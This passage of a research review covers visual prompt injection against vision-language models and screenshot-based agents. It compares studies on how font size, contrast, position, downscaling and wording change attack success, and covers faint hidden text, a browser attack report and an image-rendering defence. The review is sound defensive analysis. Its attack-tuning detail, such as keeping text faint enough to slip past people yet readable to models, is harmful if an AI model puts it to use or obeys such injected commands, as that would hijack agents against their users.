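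The same alteration helped an attacker more when the target was Claude and the images were heavily blurred. Claude's empty replies fell from 39 to 14, and the ASR against it rose from 0% to 28%. These results come from a small set of requests chosen because they worked as typed text, so the proportions would not hold for all 1,000 requests.

### Injections that compete with a user's task

Chen and colleagues varied size, contrast and position in a setting closer to the seller's pop-up. A user asked an ordinary question about a document image, and the attacker's text was meant to make the model call a tool. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right arguments. They measured each success rate on 100 documents. By default, they placed the injection at the top of the page, in a font size that fitted it on one line.

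| Font size | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 px | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| 10 px | 9% | 13% | 76% |
| 12 px | 12% | 34% | 71% |
| 14 px | 19% | 35% | 88% |
| 16 px | 24% | 43% | 82% |
| 20 px | 32% | 42% | 65% |
| 24 px | 32% | 39% | 70% |
| Default | 47% | 47% | 85% |

Text size affects the three models differently. GPT-5.5's attack success rate rises steeply up to 12 pixels and more slowly up to 16, much like the rates for the models in the jailbreak test. Changes beyond 16 pixels are small enough to be chance. With 100 documents, a measured rate of 47% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rises more gradually, reaching 32% at 20 pixels and 47% at the default size. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate is already 76% with 8-pixel text and shows no consistent trend.

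Larger text may help an attack for reasons other than legibility. A model may give more weight to a headline than to a footnote even when it can read both, particularly when it is looking for the answer to a user's question. That could explain why Claude's rate keeps rising at sizes that current models can normally read. The default setting also differs from the others in layout, because it always fits the sentence on one line. At a fixed size, a long sentence may need several lines or a short one may fill only part of the page.

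The wording of the injections may also have affected the results. Chen and colleagues refined their injections through repeated attempts at the default size, and they do not report whether they did the same at the other sizes. If they reused the same wording, attack success could have fallen at small sizes partly because the wording was refined only for the default size. An attacker who knew that the text would be small could choose words that are more likely to work even if the model misreads them.

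Gemini again differed from Claude and GPT-5.5 in the contrast test. The researchers changed the strip of colour behind the injected text from black to almost the colour of the page, in six steps. Claude's ASR fell from 47% on black to 26% at the third step and 0% at the fourth. GPT-5.5's ASR fell from 47% on black to 30% at the third step, 13% at the fourth and 0% at the last. Gemini's ASR stayed between 77% and 85%.

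If the letters were white, they differed from the strip by 77 levels at the step where attacks on Claude stopped working, and by 17 at the last step. At ordinary sizes, most people can read white letters on light grey with a difference of 77 levels, so Claude may have been able to read text that it no longer obeyed. Making a black strip paler reduces the contrast of the letters, but it also makes the strip stand out less from the page.

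Changing the text's position affected ASR as much as changing its size. When the injection moved from the top of the page to the middle, ASR fell from 47% to 0% for GPT-5.5, from 47% to 18% for Claude and from 85% to 63% for Gemini. Text in the middle may be harder to read because it overlaps the document's own text. A model may also treat text at the top of a page as instructions or a title. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but a size threshold measured with text at the top may not hold elsewhere on the page.

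### Faint text in photographs

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in photographs and sent the photographs to GPT-4-turbo without a user question. They counted an attack as successful when the model gave the output specified in the hidden text instead of describing the photograph.

They first tested size with bright purple text, which the model could easily distinguish from the background. They measured size on a relative scale, not in pixels, so the values cannot be converted to a share of the image's width. Across 800 queries at each size, ASR was 0% at a scale of 0.10, 1% at 0.15, 10% at 0.20, 26.75% at 0.25 and 37.88% at 0.30. The paper identifies 0.30 as the approximate threshold for reliable injection, but that was the largest size in this test, and ASR was still rising. In a separate test that started at a scale of 1.0 and shrank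 the text only when it didn't fit, ASR was between 73% and 100%, depending on the wording. GPT-4-turbo's ASR probably levels off above 0.30.

The effective sample is also smaller than 800 queries. The researchers used eight wordings and ran each photograph five times, which implies about 20 photographs at each size if every wording used the same ones. Runs on the same photograph are not independent, because a cluttered background makes all of them harder.

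To hide the text, the researchers matched its colour to the background and then made it slightly lighter or darker. ASR was 19% when they gave each letter the average colour of the patch behind it, brightened by 20 levels. It never exceeded 10% when they instead brightened the photograph's own pixels inside each letter. It reached 41% when they used a single colour for the whole text, the average of the region brightened by 20 levels, and better wording raised this to 64%.

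Letters in a single colour have a uniform surface against a slightly varied background. Brightening individual pixels instead leaves the texture of the pavement or water in the letters, which makes their edges harder to find. The single-colour method reached 18% even with no added brightness, presumably because few regions are perfectly uniform and the average colour differs from most of the pixels around it. Whether a model can read faint text therefore depends on more than the difference in brightness.

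In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) limited how much the hidden text could change each pixel's colour values, to at most 8, 16 or 32 levels out of 255. The experiment used 500 photographs of cats and dogs, all resized to 672 × 672 pixels, and Llava-Next-72B, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. The user asked for the animal's breed and offered four answers, and the hidden text told the model to give a particular wrong one. This instruction competed with the user's question, although the attacker needed only one wrong answer from a short list. Without an attack, the model was right 91% of the time, so it would choose any given wrong answer in about 3% of cases.

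Zhu's program placed the text wherever the background colour was most uniform. With one copy of the text in each picture, the model gave the attacker's answer at these rates:

| Font size | Share of image width | Limit of 8 levels | Limit of 16 levels | Limit of 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 25.4% | 48.6% | 65.6% |
| 30 | 4.5% | 26.6% | 48.6% | 68.0% |
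| 40 | 6.0% | 24.6% | 46.4% | 69.4% |
| 50 | 7.4% | 17.4% | 37.6% | 64.8% |

(The shares of width assume that the font sizes are in pixels.)

Quadrupling the permitted contrast raised the attack success rate from 25.4% to 65.6% at text size 20, but hardly raised it at size 10. The smaller text was too small to read whatever its contrast, but each increase in contrast helped considerably when the text was large enough to read.

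Even larger text reduced success, most of all under the strictest contrast limit. Larger letters cover more of the picture and are less likely to fit inside an area of one colour. When the letters differ from the background by only 8 levels, ordinary variation in fur or grass can be stronger than that difference. At 32 levels the letters stand out from that variation, and size 50 does almost as well as size 20. The best size for hidden text therefore depends on how much contrast the attacker can risk and how uniform the background is.

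Repeating the text also made the attack more successful, because each copy gave the model another chance to read it. With a limit of 32 levels, eight copies raised ASR from 8.4% to 25.0% at size 10, but only from 65.6% to 74.6% at size 20. Tests with a single copy may therefore underestimate the danger of a page that repeats a small message, although more copies also give a person more chances to notice.

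### When the text is already easy to read

Changing the appearance of a pop-up that is already legible may do little to raise attack success. In *EVA*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents that receive a screenshot and choose where to click. They kept the message the same and varied the pop-up's size (300 × 150, 480 × 200 or 720 × 300 pixels), horizontal position and text colour (black or red on white). An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's button.

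Across all combinations, ASR stayed between 13.3% and 19.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and between 28.3% and 40.0% for GPT-4V. When the researchers changed only the message, ASR on a larger set of tasks rose from 16.2% to 68.4% and from 23.6% to 61.4%. Lu and colleagues conclude that once a pop-up is visible, its message matters far more than its appearance.

The comparison somewhat favours that conclusion because the researchers revised the messages after each failure but tried only a fixed set of appearances. They varied the size of the box rather than the font, and every version was fully opaque with strong contrast, so the pilot did not test small or faint text. With 100 tasks in the pilot, chance could also explain most of the differences between combinations, and a real effect of a few points in either direction could have gone undetected.

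The result agrees with the flat part of the curve in Balakrishnan and colleagues but not with Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour in Chen and colleagues, where size and position continued to matter. An agent may attend to a pop-up of any size because it blocks part of the page and looks like something the agent has to deal with, whereas a line of text at the edge of a document may depend more on its prominence. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also used different models.

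### Why the pixel thresholds differ

The studies that varied font size report thresholds between about 8 and 20 pixels. This range does not mean that some models need letters more than twice as large as others.

| Study | Image width | Size at which ASR levels off | Share of width | Competing user task | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | 1,024 px | 8–10 px | 0.8–1.0% | none | any useful harmful content |
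| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | varies | 12–16 px | unknown | question about a document | one exact tool call |
| Zhu | 672 px | about 20 px | about 3% | naming a breed | one chosen wrong answer |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | varies | above a scale of 0.30 | unknown | none | one chosen output |

The attacker's goal affects the threshold. A model that misses a few words of a harmful request can still give a useful reply, but a tool call with one wrong character fails. Chen and colleagues would therefore probably find a higher threshold than Balakrishnan and colleagues even with the same model and images. Background and contrast also affect the threshold. Zhu's text had to fill about three times as much of the image's width, but it was faint and lay over photographs, and the model was older.

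Font size alone does not determine how large text is when it reaches the model, because the interface may shrink the image first. Chen and colleagues do not give the dimensions of their document images. If one were a US letter page scanned at 300 dots per inch (2550 × 3300 pixels), the limits Anthropic publishes for Claude Opus 4.7 would require shrinking it to about two-thirds of its width, which would reduce 8-pixel text to 5.3 pixels. If the page were scanned at 100 dots per inch, the image would not need shrinking, and 8-pixel text would stay at 8 pixels.

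Share of image width is a better measure for comparing images of different sizes, because shrinking an image in proportion does not change it. It can also be converted back to pixels:

effective text size = share of width × width of the model view

Text size as a percentage of image width is still not enough by itself to judge whether a model can read the text. The seller's 14-pixel text on a screen 2,560 pixels wide takes up 0.55% of the width, slightly less than the smallest text in the jailbreak test. But GPT-6 Astra at its "original" setting would receive it at 14 pixels, well above the size at which most current models can read clean text. A tester who applied the 1% threshold from 1,024-pixel images to this screenshot would wrongly conclude that the model could not read the pop-up.

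None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Both models have higher image limits that keep smaller text legible, but results from earlier models don't show whether the new ones would also follow instructions in that text more often.

### The two thresholds for faint text

Whether faint text works as a hidden attack depends on two thresholds. One is the lowest contrast at which a person notices the text in the presentation view, H. The other is the lowest contrast at which the model can read it in the model view, M. If c is the contrast of the text on the page and k is the share of that contrast that survives resizing, the text is hidden from the person and legible to the model when

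M ÷ k ≤ c < H

Suppose a model can read text that differs from its background by at least 17 levels, and a person notices the text at 25. Without resizing, an attacker could use any difference from 17 to 24 levels. If software shrinks the screenshot from 2,560 to 1,568 pixels wide, a stroke one pixel wide keeps at most 61% of its contrast. The attacker then needs at least 28 levels, and the person would notice the text. Strokes two pixels wide could keep their full contrast, but thicker letters are also easier for a person to see. Shrinking can therefore leave the attacker with only a few workable combinations of text size and colour, or none.

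The threshold M depends on the font, the background and, as the contrast test with Gemini and the other two models suggests, the model. H depends on the screen, the light in the room and how closely the person is looking. None of these experiments measures H with human participants. Zhu uses the limit on pixel changes as a substitute, and Nagaraja and colleagues estimate distortion from the average squared change in pixel values. The same numerical change may be obvious on a clear sky and invisible on gravel, so neither measure shows that people would miss the text.

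Colour can also affect people and models differently. People see fine detail mainly through differences in brightness, and blue contributes only about 7% of brightness in the standard formula for screens. A pale blue and a pale yellow can therefore be almost equally bright but have very different blue values. A model receives blue values at the same resolution as red and green values, so it could in principle read letters that a person sees only as a slight tint.

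In their October 2025 report, Brave researchers Chaikin and Sahib describe attacking Perplexity's Comet browser with instructions hidden in an image as faint light blue text on a yellow background. The user who took the screenshot was looking at the page, so the text had to be too faint for them to notice.

The report shows that an attack using faint text could work in a deployed product, but it gives no success rate. It also gives no font size or colour values, so the text's contrast cannot be compared with that used in the experiments. Chaikin and Sahib could not tell whether Comet used a separate text-recognition program, because Comet's code is not public. If it did, legibility would depend on what that program could read, and the program might process the screenshot before any downscaling for the model. Brave makes a competing browser, which gives it a commercial interest in the finding,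 although the report describes the mechanism and includes a demonstration.

The same report describes another AI browser, Fellou, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but still treated visible page text as trusted. Asking Fellou to open a page was enough to send the page's content to its model, so an attacker did not need to find a contrast between the two thresholds.

Brave reported the screenshot flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Perplexity's security team responded the next day with a post that described its defences and called malicious prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry". The company had also said that it had fixed an August vulnerability disclosed by Brave, but PPC Land reports no equivalent statement about the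 screenshot flaw.

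## Commands that are unread and commands that are read but not obeyed

An agent that ignores the seller's pop-up may have been unable to read it, or may have read it and continued with the user's task. To tell these cases apart, we need two concepts besides legibility and obedience. A model has *transcribed* the text if it copies the words correctly when asked. It has *understood the text as a command* if it can identify the action the text calls for and the target of that action.

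Suppose the agent buys the cheapest glasses and never looks for the file with the bank details. The pop-up's letters may have been only 4 pixels high when they reached the model, too small to read. The model may have read them but taken them for shop content, such as a customer review. Or it may have recognised an instruction from a stranger and declined to follow it. The record of the run is the same in all three cases, and a test counts each as a failed attack, but the agent resisted the attack only in the third. An agent that couldn't read the letters might be hijacked on a smaller monitor, where the letters stay larger, and one that took the text for a review might respond to a different wording.

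Li, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Text as Images*, used harmless questions to test recognising an instruction separately from following it. They moved each question of a standard test from the typed prompt into the picture. On a test of questions about photographs, the open-weight model Qwen-VL-Chat scored 56.6 with typed questions and 0.01 with the questions in the picture. The score rose to 30.75 when they added a typed request to answer the question in the image. The request didn't reveal the question, so the model must have been able to read many of the questions it had failed to answer. Part of the gain may have come because the request also asked for a single word or phrase, which suited the scoring.

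A model may be unable to read text in an image that people can read. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that, in two writing systems, VLMs with near-perfect accuracy on clean text did much worse on distorted words that people could still read. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), models read only one of two overlaid texts, though people could read both. A tester who can read the pop-up in a logged copy of the model view may therefore wrongly conclude that the model could read it too.

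### The same commands as text and as page images

A more direct test is to give a model the same command as text, which is always legible, and as an image. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 191 English sources from LongBench, a public collection of question-answering tasks. The sources include research papers, documents from mixed fields and sets of passages that a model has to combine. Six models received each source as text and as page images, with the same question, facts and injected command. The user's question was always given as text, and the system prompt told the model to treat the source as untrusted.

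The injected commands were of three types. *Append* was an instruction to give the normal answer followed by a marker on a new line, *Format* to give the marker and the answer on a single line, and *Replace* to give a fixed phrase instead of the answer. None is harmful by itself, but each shows whether an outsider's text controls the reply. The table gives the ASR for each model, first with the source as text and then as page images.

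| Model | Append, text → image | Format, text → image | Replace, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% → 5.01% | 71.72% → 11.35% | 98.73% → 77.96% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% → 0.00% | 72.12% → 0.00% | 29.53% → 1.12% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% → 0.00% | 5.11% → 0.00% | 0.93% → 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% → 47.27% | 97.85% → 59.79% | 30.57% → 0.24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% → 4.48% | 61.63% → 1.92% | 0.24% → 0.00% |
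| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% → 0.61% | 89.26% → 6.69% | 3.60% → 0.00% |

Every model obeyed less often when the command was in an image than when it was text, but the size of the drop depends a lot on the model and the operation. The command to replace the answer completely overrides the user's request. Among the text commands, five of the models obeyed this one least often. Qwen obeyed it most often, and still did so in 77.96% of image trials. Qwen would have looked nearly safe in a test that used only the append command. Haiku 5.5's zeros are weak evidence about the effect of images, because it rarely obeyed the text version either.

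Poor reading of the pages in general cannot explain the drop. When Liu and colleagues tested the models without an attack, their F1 scores from images were between 93% and 102% of their scores from text. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Among the 46 sources for which Qwen answered perfectly from both text and images, the append command still succeeded in 72.39% of text trials and 3.37% of image trials. A correct answer shows that the model read the relevant passage, though not necessarily the line with the command.

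Questions that required two pieces of evidence were harder for some models to answer from images. Qwen's F1 fell from 59.22 to 36.71 and GPT-5-nano's from 86.72 to 77.48, while the other four models kept at least 96% of their scores.

### Type size and page width

Legibility explains part of the effect. For 90 of the sources, Liu and colleagues exported Qwen's pages at widths of 704, 876 and 1,280 pixels, each with CSS font sizes of 20, 26 and 32. At a width of 876 pixels, increasing the font size from 20 to 32 raised the ASR of the replacement command by more than 25 percentage points, as did widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels at font size 26.

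If the layout stays the same, the wider export makes each letter about 82% taller in the image, and the larger font makes it 60% taller. Font size mattered less at high resolution, as expected if both changes have their effect by making the letters taller. Letter height also depends on the layout's width in CSS pixels, so these font sizes are not directly comparable with the thresholds from the jailbreak and injection experiments.

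Coarse pages also made Qwen worse at its ordinary task. Its F1 fell by about 13%, from 48.72 at the default setting to 42.21 at the coarsest. If an application shrinks its pages and then has a low ASR, part of the reason may be that its model can no longer read the document well.

### What changes when the letters stay the same size

Placement and wording can change how often a model obeys a command as much as type size does. The main experiment placed the commands inside the document's text. Liu and colleagues also put them on a separate page before or after the document, with an opening that referred to the user's question. On the 90 sources, Qwen obeyed the append command inside the document in 0.00% of image trials. With the command on its own page, it produced exactly the requested result in 51.11% of trials when the marker was a natural phrase and 59.44% when it was a random string.

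The random strings also show whether a model that tried to obey a command copied the string correctly. Qwen attempted nearly all the format and replacement commands that contained random strings, but it often got the string wrong, so its exact success rates were only 77.78% and 73.33%, respectively. For GPT-5-nano and Gemini, the exact success rate was within five percentage points of the attempt rate, so in nearly all their failures they did not attempt the command.

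A replacement command that repeated the user's question succeeded 18 to 30 percentage points more often than a generic one in both text and images. Adding quotations from the relevant evidence made no difference in text, but in images it made the command less effective than the generic version. Perhaps the quotations made the command look like part of the document. Moving this version farther from the evidence it quoted raised its attack success rate in images, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

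Two copies of a format command raised Qwen's attack success rate in images by 24.44 points, but repeating an append command changed the rate little. If repetition only gave the model more chances to read the text, the rate should have risen for both commands.

A single failed command is especially weak evidence of resistance. Liu and colleagues prepared 16 versions of each command, ranked them on 30 sources and tried them in that order on 60 others. Within eight attempts, Qwen's gap between text and images for the append command shrank from 37.37 to 3.33 percentage points, and format commands succeeded 100% of the time in both forms. Gemini's gaps for both commands also largely closed, while GPT-5-nano kept a significant gap for all three commands. Chen and colleagues also succeeded far more often with tool calls after refining their commands.

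### Commands that models copy out but do not carry out

Liu and colleagues used separate queries to measure reading, understanding and obedience on the same 90 sources. To test reading, they asked the model to copy the injected passage word for word without acting on it. To test understanding, they asked it to choose the requested operation from four options and give the exact target. They measured obedience in runs with the original question. All the commands were inside the document.

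| Model and command | Copied from text | Copied from image | Identified in image | Obeyed in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 2.22% | 66.86% | 6.67% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, format | 0.00% | 71.97% | 24.44% | 2.22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace | 1.11% | 75.56% | 48.89% | 76.67% |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 77.46% | 51.75% | 64.44% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5-nano, format | 80.00% | 54.44% | 55.40% | 0.00% |
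| GPT-5-nano, replace | 83.25% | 36.58% | 85.56% | 2.22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 51.11% | 91.11% | 91.11% | 37.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, format | 48.89% | 97.78% | 93.33% | 57.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replace | 98.89% | 95.56% | 98.89% | 0.00% |

Gemini copied over 90% of the append and format commands from images but obeyed far fewer. It copied and identified nearly all of the replacement commands but obeyed none. Qwen obeyed none of the append commands it had copied correctly and only 3.70% of the format commands it had copied.

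In another experiment, Liu and colleagues ran text recognition on the pages and gave Qwen the transcripts, including any reading errors, instead of the images. Qwen obeyed append and format commands in 41.80% of cases from the transcripts, 70.96% from the original text and 1.11% from the page images. Correcting the transcript's errors inside the command raised exact success by 14.44 points but obedience by only 3.33, which could be chance. Misread letters therefore mostly corrupted the marker and do not account for the fall to 1.11%.

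*Reading, Not Thinking* reports a similar effect on a harmless task. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.56% of a set of school mathematics problems when they were given as text, 30.71% when they were given as images, and 94.77% when it worked from its own transcripts of those images. It could read the problems in the images but did less work on them, and models in the study wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter when the input was an image.

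The user's instructions can also change a model's behaviour when the page stays the same. Liu and colleagues had the user either forbid or permit the operation requested in the document, without repeating what it was. Permission sharply raised Qwen's obedience to append and format commands in images, and raised Gemini's to 100%. Permission doesn't make text more legible, so both models must have been able to read many of the commands they ignored when the user forbade them. With permission, GPT-5-nano nearly always obeyed commands in text but obeyed those in images much less often, so poor reading may still partly explain why it ignored commands in images. A shopper who tells an agent to follow the steps on a page might give the same kind of permission to commands in a pop-up.

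### Where an image command sits inside the model

Because Qwen's weights are open, Liu and colleagues could look for the command in the model's internal states. They ran Qwen on a source with a command and on one with a neutral description in its place, then added the difference between the two internal states to the neutral run. Qwen carried out the operation even though the source contained no command. This worked for all three operations in both forms, but the effect was weaker for images.

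They next tested whether the internal states at the command's position determine which code the model writes. They put two random codes in the source, tied the command to one, and swapped in states from a run where it was tied to the other. Many replies switched to the other code when the source was text, but not when it was an image. Even with images, a simple classifier could tell from the states at that position which code the command used in 98.44% of runs.

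Blocking the model's access to the command's position suggests why. This cut the success of append commands from 90.63% to 0.00% in text, but only from 53.13% to 46.88% in images, where success fell to zero only when the researchers blocked the whole page. The vision encoder combines information from across the page before it reaches the language part of the model, so copies of the command end up in patches elsewhere. Replacing those other patches with patches from a clean page also stopped the attack. For Qwen, then, hiding the command's region after the image has been encoded is too late. These experiments cover one model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

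### Turning text into images as a defence

If models obey commands in images less readily than commands in text, an application can defend itself by turning outsiders' text into images. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes this defence under the name Pictionary. The application draws every document and tool result as an image of black text on a white page, while the user's request and the system prompt stay as text.

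Six models first received harmless instructions, such as replying with a particular word, and followed nearly all of them, whether typed or in an image. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, Claude Haiku 4.5 was about twice as likely to follow the typed one, and Kimi-K2.6 was about 300 times as likely. Since the models could read and follow instructions in images, a failure to read them does not explain the preference for typed text.

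Zhang and colleagues then tested the defence against attackers who adapted to it. They ran two automated searches and had seven experts attack it for 144 hours. They tried every attack they found on six models, in both forms, using banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. They counted a task as compromised if any attack succeeded.

| Model | Injection as text | Injection as image |
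|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The defence helped some models a lot and Gemini hardly at all. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the difference is one task out of just over forty. Claude Haiku 4.5's figure for text also depends on the set-up. With the default system prompt, its reported ASR was zero, and it often put off payments that lacked details. The researchers changed the prompt to tell it that it had enough information to act. With the default prompt, this caution would have looked like resistance to injection.

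Copying errors may contribute to the protection, because an attack fails if the agent obeys it but drops a zero from the account number. With fixed attacks on AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 mini completed the attacker's goal exactly in 7.7% of tasks when the injection was an image, and in 12.3% when attempts with wrong details also counted. Some attempts also had wrong details when the injection was text (the rates were 29.2% and 32.3%), so misread letters cannot explain all of these errors.

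Copying errors also affect legitimate work. Two of three models solved 9 to 10 percentage points fewer software problems when tool results came as images, because an edit has to match the existing code exactly. Long documents caused the same problem as full-page screenshots. Zhang and colleagues note that shrinking a very tall image can make its text unreadable. On tasks with long tool results, GPT-5.4 mini completed 28% from one tall image, 49% from separate page images and 48% from text. Its ASR was 0% with either kind of image, so the attacks still failed when the text was readable again, but ASR was only 2% with text.

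Liu and colleagues confirm that rendering text as images lowers ASR on average, but it did little to stop Qwen from replacing answers. A few extra attempts also removed most of the protection against append and format commands for Qwen and Gemini. Larger type and sharper pages made the document easier for the model to read but also helped the attacker. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and in both the defence was weak once the attacker could try several commands.

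Rendering does not protect an agent that works from screenshots, because the seller's pop-up already arrives as an image. The agent may still give the pop-up less weight than typed text, depending on its training. Zhang and colleagues trained three open-weight models to follow harmless instructions in images, with no attacks in the training data, and the attack success rate of image injections rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. They suggest that training agents to operate graphical interfaces could have the same effect.

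### What a transcription probe can measure

A transcription probe is a separate query that asks the model to copy out the injected text. It is the most direct way to test whether the text is legible to a commercial model, whose internal states outsiders cannot inspect. The probe produces both false positives and false negatives.

A model asked to copy text may obey it instead. Qwen copied at most 2.22% of the commands that Liu and colleagues gave it as text, where legibility is not a problem. For the replacement command, 89 of 90 replies carried it out. A tester who took every failed copy to mean the text was illegible would have classed nearly all of these commands as unreadable, even though the model was most vulnerable to them.

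One remedy is to count any command that the model obeys as read. Another is to test a neutral sentence in the same font, size and position. GPT-5-nano and Gemini copied neutral passages accurately, even though GPT-5-nano copied only about half of the append and format commands from images.

Models may also decline to copy a page. Zhang and colleagues report that ten models copied at least 97.2% of the words on rendered AgentDojo pages, but this figure excludes pages that a model declined to transcribe. If models decline suspicious pages more often, the figure is least informative about those pages, which matter most here.

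A model can also have high average accuracy and still misread the words an attack depends on. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 99.4% of all words correctly, but only 92.7% of those containing digits or parts of email and web addresses. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, the error rate of transcripts correlated only weakly (0.238) with how well models answered from the same images.

The wording of the probe matters too. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* used a plain request to transcribe all text and a guided one that told the model to look for two overlaid texts and how to find each. The guided probe better measures the most a model can read, but an agent comparing prices has no such guidance. Neither probe should contain the injected words, because a model can repeat or guess text it cannot see. The study's human participants were told to write only what they could read and otherwise leave the answer blank, and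 a probe can include the same instructions.

Combining the probe with the agent's task saves a query but can ruin both results. When *Reading, Not Thinking* asked models to extract the text and then solve the problem in one reply, InternVL3-8B's accuracy on a science test fell from 91.30% to 0.00%. In an injection test, a similar drop would look like a failed attack. A separate query avoids this, but it tests the model under different conditions from the attack. The probe also has to use the same model view as the attack.

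## How illegible text lowers measured attack success

Suppose a tester puts the seller's pop-up on a hundred shop pages, runs an agent on each and reports an ASR of 20%. That figure may understate how often the model obeys text it can read. The argument has five steps:

1. The tester counts a trial as a success if the agent does what the pop-up asks, and as a failure otherwise.
2. Software shrinks each screenshot before the model receives it.
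3. In some trials, shrinking makes the pop-up illegible to the model.
4. A model cannot follow an instruction it cannot read, so these trials end in failure.
5. The ASR is therefore lower than the rate at which the model obeys the injections it can read.

The attack success rate needs no correction if the model can read every injection in the test, and many current models can read text of ordinary size even after resizing. Legibility is more likely to vary in a test that mixes websites, font sizes or window sizes.

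The ASR is roughly the product of the probabilities of presence (P), legibility (L), obedience (O) and completion (C):

ASR = P × L × O × C

Someone who asks whether a model resists injection wants to know O, but a test that records only outcomes measures the whole product.

The fourth step has exceptions, because an agent can click the attacker's button by accident. If A is the rate at which this happens when the model cannot read the text, and P and C are both 1, then

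ASR = L × O + (1 − L) × A

A is close to zero when the attacker needs an exact tool call, but not when the attacker needs a click on one of a few buttons.

A low value of P, L or C can hide a high value of O. Cao and colleagues saw this with C when they tested UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate graphical interfaces. It attempted the malicious task in 78.95% of their Amazon tests and 70% of their Messenger tests but never completed it. Its ASR of 0% reflects poor computer skills, since it often clicked in the wrong place or on buttons that did not exist.

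### Two invented models

In this invented example, every injection is in the screenshot and the agent completes whatever it attempts, so only legibility and obedience vary.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Injections the model can read | 40% | 95% |
| Readable injections it obeys | 50% | 25% |
| Measured ASR | 20% | 23.75% |
| ASR if all the text were legible | 50% | 25% |

Model A looks slightly safer in the test, but it follows readable injections twice as often as model B. If a company chose A for its lower ASR, the rate could rise to 50% once staff used the agent on smaller monitors, where layouts are narrower and letters are larger in the image the model receives.

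The same problem affects comparisons between versions of one model. Suppose an upgrade to model A raises its input resolution, so that it can read 95% of the injections instead of 40%. If its obedience stays at 50%, its ASR rises from 20% to 47.5%, although the model is no more likely to follow an injection it can read. If better training also lowers its obedience to 30%, the ASR still rises, to 28.5%. Obedience would have to fall to about 21% to keep the ASR at 20%.

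Real upgrades change text size enough for this to matter. On a 2560 × 1440 screen, a 9-pixel footnote shrinks to about 5 pixels in the image the model receives under Anthropic's older image limits, but stays at 9 under the newer ones. If a developer chooses a lower detail setting to save tokens, the text shrinks, and the ASR may fall even though the model hasn't changed.

Agents that read the page's text as well as its screenshot complicate the comparison further. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that an attacker can reach both kinds of agent with ordinary text in a comment or review. If model A received the pop-up's words from the HTML, it could read all of them, and its ASR would be 50% if it followed commands from HTML and screenshots equally often. But models generally follow commands more often when they are given as text than as images, so the gap between the two agents would reflect both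 legibility and how often the model follows commands it can read. Testing with screenshots sharp enough for the model to read would separate these effects.

A failed attack is better evidence of resistance when the agent reads HTML than when it sees only a screenshot, as long as the software that cleans up the page's code doesn't remove the injected text. A tester who checks only the screenshot may classify a trial as illegible even though the agent read the injection in the code.

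### The browser-use and computer-use results

*VPI-Bench* (Cao et al.) does not state the screen size, the text size or how the agents' software resized screenshots, and it does not describe testing whether the agents could read the injected text. The researchers have published their code and web pages, so another team could measure the sizes, the resizing and the legibility.

Their 2025 results include a large gap between browser-use and computer-use agents. The browser-use agents could get the injected text from the HTML, while the computer-use agents depended on screenshots. Illegible text is therefore one possible explanation. The two frameworks produced these results with the same model, Claude Sonnet 3.7:

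| Site | Computer-use: attempted | Computer-use: completed | Browser-use: attempted | Browser-use: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 47.8% | 31.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Booking.com | 59.4% | 36.7% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| BBC | 19.4% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 59.0% | 46.2% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Email | 38.5% | 37.2% | 41.7% | 36.7% |

Illegible screenshots cannot explain the Messenger results, where the computer-use agent attempted the attack more than twice as often as the other agent. The comparison covers only 13 test cases for one framework and 10 for the other, each run three times.

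The two frameworks also faced different tasks. The 219 computer-use cases involve files and commands on the user's machine, while the 87 browser-use cases involve Google Drive and online accounts. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic's safety training and to an extra layer of defence in its computer-use framework. Both frameworks ran Sonnet 3.7, so safety training cannot explain the gap in this table, but the extra layer could.

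How the test pages were built may also have contributed. Cao and colleagues built the shopping and news pages from screenshots of real sites and added pop-ups, but rebuilt the Messenger and email interfaces in full. If the shop page was mostly an image, the pop-up may have been nearly the only text and the only working button in the page's HTML. That would help explain why browser-use agents attempted almost every attack on the three sites with pop-ups and far fewer on the other two.

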